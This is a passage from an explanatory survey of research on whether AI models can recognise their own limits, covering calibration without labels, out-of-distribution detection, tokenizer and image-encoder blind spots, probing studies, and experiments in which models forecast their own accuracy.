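A weaker goal is to find out how far to trust a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proved that no method can guarantee a good estimate of this error without labels that mark which answers are correct.

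The proof compares two worlds. Suppose that a model gives every answer with 100% confidence. In the first world all its answers are right, so its calibration error is 0. In the second they are all wrong, so the error is 1. The questions, answers, confidence levels and internal signals are the same in both worlds, and only the truth differs. Any method that uses no labels must therefore produce the same estimate v in both. Its mistakes in the two worlds add up to at least 1:

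|v − 0| + |v − 1| ≥ 1

So the estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two worlds. By the same argument, if the model is right 100% of the time in one world and 90% in the other, the estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

Wang applies this result to using a second model as a judge, however capable that model is, and to checking whether a model gives consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A model that always makes the same mistake would pass the consistency check. Full access to the model's weights and training data doesn't remove the limit either, unless that access narrows down how confidence and accuracy could be related.

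The proof treats every combination of answers and truth as possible, but a judge that can multiply reliably can rule out 54 as the answer to 7 × 8. That ability serves the same purpose as a label. The bound therefore applies fully to a judge only when its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and measuring how strongly they are related requires some labels.

Confidence can still be useful under the theorem. When Wang tested three models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, their more confident answers were more often right. But confidence alone can't guarantee the size of the remaining gap.

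Labels solve the problem, but many may be necessary. Wang shows that with m labelled answers and an error rate of ε, the uncertainty about calibration error is roughly

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

where L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. With L = 1 and an error rate of 15%, MMLU's 14,042 questions leave an uncertainty of about 0.022. A test with 198 questions and an error rate of 50% leaves about 0.14. Choosing which confidence levels to test is more efficient and reduces the uncertainty to roughly √(ε/m), or about 0.003 for MMLU.

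The more accurate a model is, the more labels it takes to detect a calibration error as large as its error rate. If the error rate is ε, this takes about 1/ε labels, so a model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers needs about 1,000. With far fewer, a tester would probably not see a single mistake.

### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

A model could try to recognise inputs unlike those in its training data and decline to answer them, instead of judging its answers. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. For example, a medical classifier might receive scans from a hospital whose equipment was not represented in its training data. As in Gold's game, the learner gets only positive examples, because its training data contain only familiar inputs.

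Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can learn to detect inputs from outside the training distribution in every situation. One obstacle is that the same input can sometimes come from either the training distribution or an unfamiliar one. The best decision then depends on how often each distribution produces that input, but the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar one.

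Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The familiar inputs might fill the whole interval, or they might be a million scattered points, with unfamiliar inputs in the gaps between them. A sample of 100 familiar inputs would look much the same in both cases, but a new number that falls in a gap would be familiar only in the first. Collecting more examples would distinguish these two cases, but a larger set of scattered points could always cause the same problem.

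The task becomes learnable if the learner can assume a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough.

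Another workable assumption is that the probability of different inputs varies smoothly, with a known limit on how sharply it can change, which rules out the scattered points. But if the familiar and unfamiliar regions can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way, no fixed number of examples is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri call this a no-free-lunch theorem for out-of-distribution detection.

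In practice, detectors often work reasonably well. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as clear separation, and that real tests may be closer to the average case than the worst case. Fang and colleagues find that detecting unfamiliar images is learnable when they clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

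Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of a model's limits. For example, the small transformers failed to learn eight-bit parity even though none of the inputs were unfamiliar. A detector that rejected unfamiliar lengths would also have discarded correct answers from the transformers that solved majority on strings longer than those in training.

### What corrective feedback changes

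Real language models learn from more than correct examples. After initial training on text, they are usually trained further on people's ratings of their answers, and often on automatic checks such as whether a program runs correctly. Karbasi and colleagues see their result on labelled errors as a theoretical reason why such feedback has been so useful. The initial training text also contains some corrections, such as arguments over mistaken proofs, along with many uncorrected errors.

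The impossibility proofs also require success on every language in a list, however each language is presented. A particular model may face an easier problem, and its inductive bias may suit that problem. None of these proofs rules out a given model recognising most of its mistakes.

Recognising a limit can also be much easier than overcoming it. A transformer that can't compute parity could still learn that its answers to parity questions are right only half the time. A few hundred labelled answers would be enough to establish this, and the model would only need to recognise that a question is about parity to use the result.

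However, a model gets feedback on only some of the questions it will receive. The proof about labelled errors requires every possible statement to be labelled eventually. With fewer labels, a model has to infer from the errors it has seen where others will occur, which again depends on its inductive bias. Corrections on five-digit multiplication might lead it to expect more trouble with ten digits, and it would probably be right. But the counting limits that Dai and Fan measured could depend heavily on the separator between items, so corrections collected with one separator could badly mislead a model about how far it can count with another.

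## Letters and images that models misread

Changing a separator also changes the tokens that a language model receives. Before any input reaches the main network, a tokenizer converts the text and an encoder, usually a separate network, converts the images. If this conversion discards a detail, later parts of the model cannot recover it.

### The same-code argument

Suppose a camera converts colour pictures to grey with a standard brightness formula, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, rounded to a whole number. A bright red patch with the values (255, 0, 0) and a dark green one with the values (0, 130, 0) both become grey level 76. A model that receives only the grey picture must give the same answer for both patches when asked whether the patch is red or green, and also when asked how sure it is.

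In general, let E be the encoder, F the rest of the model and q any question. For two inputs x and y,

if E(x) = E(y), then F(E(x), q) = F(E(y), q)

If the model chooses its words partly at random, the probabilities are the same for both inputs. When x and y are equally common and need different answers, no model can be right more than half the time. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses a more general result, the data-processing inequality:

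I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; H)

Here V is the correct answer, H is the internal code, Y is the output, and I is the amount of information, in bits, that one contains about another. The patch's colour is one bit of information, but the grey level contains none of it, so the output can't either.

A model can still report this limit correctly. "I can't tell these two colours apart" is true for both patches, so the model can give that answer each time. But it can't discover this by comparing the patches, so it has to learn it from another source, such as labelled errors or a description of the camera. The argument depends on the code being the model's only information about the input. A caption would add information, and a tool that enlarges part of a picture would give the encoder a new input.

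### How a tokenizer hides spelling

Tokenizers don't normally cause this problem, because software can turn the tokens back into the original text. The letters are hidden but not lost.

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into *str*, *aw* and *berry*. To count the r's, the model must have learned that *str* contains one, *aw* none and *berry* two. In capitals after an opening quotation mark, the same word becomes *'S*, *TR*, *AW*, *B* and *ERRY*. Sixteen such variants together use 22 different tokens, and the model has to learn the spelling of each token.

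A language model can learn how its tokens are spelled indirectly, because its training text includes words that people have spelled out. Kaushal and Mahowald suggested in 2022 that models also learn from related strings that the tokenizer splits in different ways. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them correctly, and the weakest model spelled 59%.

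To locate this knowledge of spelling, the researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In three of the four models, probes could read the first letter from the token's initial vector more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter. In the higher layers, probes could read almost every letter as the model spelled out the word. The models therefore assemble much of the spelling as they run.

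### Why letter counting goes wrong

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on four tasks. The models had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't spell the word out first.

| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | *s* in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
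| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | *e* in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | *n* in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Tokenization does not appear to be the main obstacle to counting letters. The number of tokens in a word had an average correlation of only −0.05 with correct counts, compared with −0.21 for the length of the word and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. Tokenization mattered more for finding positions. GPT-4o made more mistakes when the letter was inside a long token, with a correlation of about −0.25 in both position tasks.

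Tokenization may still contribute to counting errors despite these figures. All seven models read tokens, so the study compares different ways of splitting words, not tokens with letters. Rabe and colleagues came closer to that comparison by training two models of about 900 million weights on the same text in the same order. In one model, they added information about each token's spelling to its initial vector. Accuracy at counting letters was 27.4% with this information and 12.6% without it, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position was 16.2% with it and 10.3% without it. Neither model could spell a word backwards. The lack of spelling information therefore explains some of the errors, but the model that had this information still got most counts wrong.

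A more thorough change is to have the model read bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues reported in *Bolmo* (December 2025) that all leading language models still used tokens made of words or parts of words. They converted such a model, Olmo 3 7B, into one that reads bytes, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. A small network processes the bytes and groups them into patches for the original transformer. The new model was much better at tasks involving characters and remained competitive on standard tests. The change of input may not explain the whole gain, because the training data included exercises modelled on CUTE, a test of character skills.

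Leading models now answer the original strawberry question correctly, but this is weak evidence that they count letters well. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on altered versions of the question. An extra r in "strawberry" and an added parenthesis misled Gemini. Rabe and colleagues also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the original question.

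These failures were selected, so they do not show how often such errors occur. Newer models have since appeared, but even Claude Fable 5 had a limit in Dai and Fan's counting tests.

### Correct counts that don't reach the answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the correct letter count inside twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes at the end of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model's answer was wrong.

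The last layers seemed to override this information. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions had the same problem.

However, a successful probe may be relying on something other than a count. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Character Information in Language Models* that a word must be fairly long to contain the same letter three times. In their first set of questions, word length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right 31% of the time. Probes beat the best prediction from such clues in only 2 of 16 models. After the researchers redesigned the questions to remove the most obvious clues, probes did so in 14.

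On the redesigned questions, the probes were about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, regardless of model size. Even this gap may exaggerate how much knowledge the models failed to use, because the probes learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while each model had only three in its prompt. Datta and colleagues tested their probes on new words, but the probes may still have used clues such as length, so their 80% may be too high.

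Writing out the steps doesn't always lead a model to answer with the right count. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* describes a model that wrote a long chain of thought about how many r's are in "strawberry" and then answered 6, which was the number of r's in everything it had written rather than in the word.

### Pictures with nearly the same code

Image encoders can lose information because they compress millions of pixel values into far fewer numbers. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have used an encoder called CLIP. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Details that captions rarely mention, such as which way a dog is facing, may therefore have little effect on the picture's vector.

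*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of pictures that look clearly different but have similar CLIP codes. It measured the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = u·v / (|u| |v|)

A CLIP-blind pair is two images whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The researchers wrote a question about each of 150 pairs, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?", and asked it separately for each image. A model got credit only if it answered correctly for both.

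Models should score low on this test if the same-code argument is correct. If both pictures had exactly the same code, a model would answer "left" with the same probability p for each. When one dog faces left and the other faces right, the chance of answering both correctly is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

Most of the models tested in 2023 and 2024 scored below 25%, while people answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher, but GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. Models built on CLIP also tended to fail on the kinds of detail that CLIP handled badly. Replacing part of CLIP's output with DINOv2's made one model better at these questions, although replacing too much made it worse at following instructions. The improvement is good evidence that the encoder caused some of the errors.

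However, the codes in a CLIP-blind pair are similar but not identical, and a later network could amplify a small difference. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) notes that CLIP matches pictures with captions through a simple comparison of vectors, whereas a language model can extract information stored in a more complicated form. In *Readout Blindness* (2026), standard matching scores were right about half the time on a test of directions such as left and right, which is about what guessing would achieve. Another way of reading frozen encoders reached about 90% on the same test.

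### Pictures whose answer is in the code

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility with BlindTest, seven tasks that people find very easy, such as counting how many times two lines cross, deciding whether two circles overlap, and naming the circled letter in a word. Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Models usually did much better when the shapes or letters were farther apart.

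Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open models. The table compares the probes with the complete models.

| Task | Encoder | Guessing | Probe on the encoder | Complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting line crossings | CLIP | 33.3% | 99.5% | 33.1% |
| Counting line crossings | SigLIP | 33.3% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Detecting overlapping circles | CLIP | 50% | 99.8% | 73.2% |
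| Detecting overlapping circles | SigLIP | 50% | 100% | 83.6% |

The encoders' output contained the information needed to answer, but the language models failed to use it. Probes did equally well on the vectors passed to the language model, so the step between the two networks had not lost the information. However, each probe had trained on thousands of labelled pictures for a single task, while the language model has to handle any question. Probes trained only on circles that were far from touching also did poorly on circles that nearly touched.

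A comparison of two other models doesn't rely on probes. Both used the same encoder, but one had a language model with 0.5 billion weights and the other had one with 72 billion. The larger model was much better at naming the circled letter, so the smaller one must have failed to use some useful information in the encoder's output.

Expectations from training can also affect the answer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted pictures with more than five overlapping circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, probably because the pictures resembled the Olympic logo. Extra reasoning did not help on BlindTest, where Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 73% and its reasoning version averaged 72%.

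Models have improved since then, but they still make errors on simple visual questions. On three groups of questions in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 42%, 71% and 65%, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 56%, 85% and 84%. In *SenseBench* (2026), which tests the perception of basic visual properties in satellite and aerial images, people scored 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.4 62%. Newer versions of these models now exist. The scores cannot show whether an error began in the encoder or after it, because finding the source requires looking inside the model.

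### What lost and unused information mean for self-report

If the encoder has lost a detail, the model can't recover it by processing the same code again or rating its confidence. The model can still give a general warning, such as "I often confuse left and right in pictures", if it has learned this from earlier errors. Some losses also show in the code. A blurred photograph has a different code from a sharp one, so a model might detect the blur even if it can't tell what the picture shows. With a CLIP-blind pair, the loss may not show in the code, because both pictures are clear.

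If the detail is in the code but the model doesn't use it, an accurate self-report is possible in principle. But the layers that fail to use the detail for the answer may also fail to use it for the report. More training might fix both the answer and the report, and a probe might detect the error in the meantime.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to find where errors arise in four open vision-language models. Their questions required both recognising something and knowing a fact about it, such as where an insect in a photograph is native to. They sorted the results with a series of tests:

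1. They asked whether the picture showed the correct insect, and then asked the same about three wrong ones. If the model got any of these wrong, they counted it as not recognising the insect.
2. If it recognised the insect but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the insect's name in the question.
3. If the model was now right, they concluded that it had the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture. If it was still wrong, they counted the fact as unknown.

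Unknown facts were usually the largest group, at 51% to 64% of questions about plants and animals and about 37% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Failures to recognise the subject made up 6% to 26%, and failures to recall a known fact made up 13% to 21%. Most errors therefore occurred after the model had recognised the subject. However, the recognition test is fairly easy, and a model could pass it with only a rough idea of what the picture shows.

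Vo and colleagues also degraded some pictures until the models no longer recognised them. They then trained probes to predict each kind of failure before the model began its answer. On the measure in the table, a perfect probe would score 100.

| What the probe had to predict | Guessing | Best probe, average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 74.5 | 86.7 |
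| Whether a recognition failure is due to a degraded picture | 31.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the model answers correctly once it has recognised the subject | 29.6 | 62.7 |
| Whether naming the subject would correct a wrong answer | 49.8 | 53.5 |

The probes easily detected degraded pictures, as expected if the damage leaves a trace in the image encoding. But the damage was artificial, and natural problems may be harder to detect. The probes could barely distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it had failed to recall, although these problems need different remedies.

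Choosing a remedy from the probes' predictions raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. GPT-5 applied the remedy by repairing the picture, identifying its subject, rewording the question or supplying facts, and the original model then answered again. Much of the gain probably came from GPT-5's own knowledge, since supplying facts helped most in the majority of tests. The probes were separate classifiers trained on labelled outcomes, so their success does not show that a model can predict its own visual accuracy when asked.

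## Models asked in advance where they will fail

The probes that Vo and colleagues trained could predict some visual errors, but they were separate from the models that made the errors. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked each model to forecast its own accuracy on several kinds of visual task before it answered any test questions.

Kim and Moon tested 27 open models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They sorted 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks into 13 kinds of task, such as counting, reading text and solving maths problems from a diagram. For each kind, they gave the model a one-sentence definition and two example questions with their images, then asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would answer correctly. They averaged the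 replies to three wordings of the prompt and scored the forecasts on 11 of the kinds. In the main tests, they turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available.

Most open models were overconfident. On average they forecast 84% accuracy and achieved 72%. The strongest proprietary models were underconfident, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 forecasting 12 and 18 percentage points below their actual accuracy. GPT-6.1 Terra's average forecast was 86%, close to its actual 87%, but it forecast its lowest accuracy on finding small objects in large images, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%.

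### Shared difficulty and particular weaknesses

To test whether models knew which tasks were hard, Kim and Moon compared seven kinds of task in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' forecasts were right about which kind was harder 52% of the time, about as often as guessing. Predictions based on the other open models' average accuracy were right 94% of the time, because most tasks that are hard for one model are hard for all of them. When models were asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, only 42% of their choices were right, and two thirds of all answers named the kind that came first.

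With other examples in the prompt, the 52% rose to between 58% and 68%, which is still far below 94%. Oddly, models did slightly better when the prompt asked about "a typical vision-language model", picking the kind that was harder for the model itself 59% of the time.

A model could match the 94% using only information about what is hard for models in general. To test whether the forecasts also contained information about a model's own weaknesses, Kim and Moon removed the part shared across models. The table shows four of the 11 kinds for GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model with typical results.

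| Kind of task | Other models' average | GLM's accuracy | Accuracy above or below the line | GLM's forecast | Forecast above or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small objects | 66% | 76% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 72% | 81% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Spatial relations | 86% | 88% | −4 | 80% | −3 |
| Visual maths | 57% | 52% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

The line for accuracy is a straight line fitted across all 11 kinds, and it predicts GLM's accuracy from that of the other models. GLM scored 88% on spatial relations and 76% on small objects. But spatial relations were much easier for the other models, so the line predicts 92% for GLM on spatial relations and 68% on small objects. Spatial relations therefore count as a weakness particular to GLM, and small objects count as a strength.

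Kim and Moon fitted a second line to the forecasts and correlated the differences from this line with the differences from the first. This partial correlation is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall exactly with the model's particular strengths. It is zero if they follow only the shared difficulty, or if the model forecasts the same accuracy for everything. GLM's was +0.33, because its forecasts differed from the line in the same direction as its actual accuracy for reading text and visual maths, but in the opposite direction for small objects.

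Across the 26 open models that followed the answer format, the average was +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. With other examples in the prompt, it was between 0.02 and 0.05. The forecasts therefore reflected little or no knowledge of each model's particular weaknesses, although the models did have such weaknesses. About 44% of the variation in accuracy came from the kind of task and 36% from the model's overall level. The remaining 20% was specific to how a given model did on a given kind of task, and noise from the limited number of questions could not explain most of it.

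Models also wrongly predicted how their accuracy would change with the image. Every open model underestimated how much its accuracy would drop as the number of objects to count increased, and 22 of the 27 predicted almost the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. Most overestimated the drop from heavy blur, often predicting zero accuracy, even though guessing on multiple-choice questions would have kept them well above zero. The average drop across the other models nearly always predicted a model's drop more accurately than its own forecast did.

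Some of the forecasts may repeat what models learned from text about AI. Three Mistral models often forecast 0%, in many cases adding that they could not process images, although they were processing images at the time. Excluding these models hardly changed how often the forecasts were right about which kind was harder.

### What past results teach a model

Kim and Moon next added to the prompt a record of the model's past answers, each marked right or wrong. With 15 answers per kind, the average error of the forecasts fell from 22 to 12 percentage points. The same answers without the marks reduced the error only to 19. Repeating the share of correct answers in the record would have given an error of about 9, so most models did not make full use of the record. When Kim and Moon presented another model's record as the model's own, all 26 models moved their forecasts towards it.

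*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found something similar when models had to forecast their behaviour instead of their accuracy. Given a model's measured history, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behaviour better than the model did (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19), so the useful information was in the record and available to an outsider.

A model's record covers kinds of tasks it has already tried. To see whether models could learn to anticipate weaknesses on new kinds of tasks, Kim and Moon trained three models to forecast their own accuracy and tested them on kinds left out of training. They also trained each model on a different model's accuracy. The table shows the average forecast minus the actual accuracy, in percentage points, and how often a model correctly chose which of two unfamiliar kinds of tasks it would do better on.

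| Model | Measure | Untrained | Trained on its own results | Trained on another model's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Forecast minus actual | +15.6 | +2.3 | −7.5 |
| | Correct choices | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Forecast minus actual | +12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 |
| | Correct choices | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Forecast minus actual | +14.8 | +0.2 | +7.6 |
| | Correct choices | 50% | 68% | 52% |

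The models learned how accurate they were overall. Those trained on a weaker model's results became underconfident, and GLM, trained on a stronger model's results, remained overconfident. They did not learn which kinds of task were hard for them. Two of the three chose better after training on another model's results than after training on their own, and choosing by the other models' average accuracy was right in at least 94% of the same pairs.

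GLM is only an apparent exception. Its partial correlation rose from about zero to +0.36 after training on its own results, but to +0.40 after training on the results of a model that tended to be strong where GLM was weak, so GLM's own results cannot be what raised it. Each model had only 21 to 25 kinds of task to learn from, and models might learn more from a more varied set.

Even this training would help a model that passes its weakest kinds of task to a stronger system. The three models' scores rose from 0.10 to 0.59, on a scale where ordering the tasks randomly scores 0 and ordering them by actual accuracy scores 1. Training on another model's results gave 0.49, and ordering the tasks by the other models' average accuracy gave 0.84.

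### What appears once a model starts answering

Kim and Moon then let each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged its answer probabilities. For an answer of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. They scored the five-question average the same way as the forecasts.

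| Signal, averaged over the open models | Partial correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecast before answering | +0.12 |
| Confidence stated right after each answer | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |
| Other models' answer probability on the same questions | −0.01 |

With five questions per kind, the answer probability correlated positively in 23 of the 26 open models. Other models' probabilities showed no correlation on average, so the signal does not come from the questions alone. The two proprietary models that return probabilities showed the same pattern. With all questions, the correlation for answer probability was +0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with −0.03 and −0.45 for their forecasts.

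So a model's output probabilities can contain information about its particular weaknesses that is missing from its written answers. Anyone who can read the probabilities has the same information, so this is not evidence of introspection. The result is also consistent with Wang's proof that confidence alone cannot guarantee an estimate of calibration error, because Kim and Moon needed labelled answers to establish the correlation.

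The signal is also too weak to rely on alone. Handing off tasks in order of answer probability scored only 0.11 with five questions per kind and 0.22 with all the questions. Kim and Moon trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after reading five of its own unmarked answers. Its estimates then tracked its particular losses in accuracy on degraded images somewhat better, but another model trained to read the same answers did about as well.

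The models' internal vectors might have contained information about where they would fail, even if it didn't affect their forecasts. Kim and Moon tested this by training linear probes on three models' vectors from just before each forecast. Across kinds of task, the probes' partial correlations with accuracy were −0.38, −0.24 and +0.22, and none was reliably above zero. Across image conditions, the probe for GLM reached +0.44, but probes on the other two models' vectors predicted GLM's accuracy almost as well. The probes had only about 23 kinds of task or 70 image conditions to learn from, so Kim and Moon conclude only that they found no such information. A larger search might find some.

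Reasoning might also help, but only two models were retested with it turned on. Both became less overconfident. Gemma-4-31B's forecasts were then right about which kind was harder in 78% of pairs, up from 64%, and Qwen3.8-27B's were right in 56%, up from 21%. When asked directly to choose between two kinds, neither model did better than chance.

### Forecasting success on a single task

A model forecasting how well it will do on a kind of task has to rely on general knowledge. When it is asked about a single question, it can use its processing of that question, which may already include part of the work of answering it. That would explain why text models, which researchers usually ask about single questions, often forecast better than the vision-language models did.

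In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one. The researchers turned reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before making the forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at giving higher forecasts to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

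A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1, a faulty one cost $1, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in the prompt. Half of the tasks were solvable, so on average a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing, and one that accepted only the solvable tasks would earn $4.50.

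Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and its forecasts were still too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

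The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that they had all failed. A model could therefore do well just by knowing what is hard for models in general, so the experiment could not show whether a model knew its own particular weaknesses.

The third experiment used 499 software repairs, each allowing up to 70 actions such as running a command. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with a task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they went on to complete. It also rose, more slowly, on repairs they went on to fail, so the forecasts separated the two groups less well towards the end than at the start. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and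 reasoning models did no better than the others. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more negative result with exam questions. The study compared each model's difficulty ratings for questions it had answered wrongly with its ratings for questions it had answered correctly. Most models rated the wrongly answered question as harder in only about 55% of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 67%, where guessing would give 50%. But the prompt included the correct answer and asked how hard each question would be for students, so a model that rated a question as easy might still have predicted that it would get the question wrong itself.

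### Training that improves single-question forecasts

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had a model choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. They first sampled five answers to each problem. They labelled a maths problem as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three were. They then trained the model by trial and error (reinforcement learning), rewarding it when its choice matched the label.

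Qwen3-4B improved from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, on a score that weights both choices equally and where 1 is perfect. It kept its ability to solve problems, but supervised training on the bare labels left models with only about a third of their maths performance on average. Models trained with reinforcement learning on maths or science also made better choices about programming problems, which that training did not include.

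A model could achieve this by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. Yang and colleagues tested this on 722 programming problems, using OLMoE as the comparison model. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the model's choices still correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. When they reversed the two models' roles, the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.09. This is good evidence that the choices reflect something particular to the model, although a single comparison model is a weaker measure of shared difficulty than the average of 26 models that Kim and Moon used.

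The trained models wrote a short rationale before choosing, and might have begun to solve the problem there. But a version that chose first did about as well, so the rationale does not seem to be necessary.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to forecast their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They used a probe to read each forecast from the model's final vector before the model answered. On topics left out of training, these forecasts correlated with actual accuracy at 0.73 on average. Forecasts that the models stated in words without this training had a correlation of 0.04, though part of the difference may come from using a probe.

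The forecasts did not always track accuracy. For questions unlike those in training, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is about 0.88, whichever option is right. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 1%, but a forecast based on consistency would still be high.

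Both patterns appeared in Qwen3.5-9B. For arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its forecasts correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. For medical topics left out of training, they correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The forecasts were much too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. Forecasts from models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested the models on medicine or science.

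Training on labelled results can teach a model how well it performs on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it seems to fall back on a signal that is high for any answer it strongly favours, right or wrong. Answer probability would also miss errors learned from false statements in the training text, which, Yax and colleagues point out, may make a wrong answer just as probable as a right one.

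*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trained a model to judge which tasks it could do, without using correct answers. The model generated tasks and judged eight times whether it could do each one. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority, so a model that consistently misjudged a task would have received the full reward. On a test of whether a model's later judgements matched its earlier ones, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.6% to 43.0%. It also became better at recognising questions that have no answer. Neither test measures whether a model can forecast its own failures.

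### Architecture or training data

None of these experiments directly tests whether the failures that models predicted or missed come from their architecture or their training data. If all the models count large groups badly, the cause could be a design they share or a shortage of suitable examples in the data they all learned from. A weakness found in only some models could also come from either, because the models differ in image encoder, size and training data all at once.

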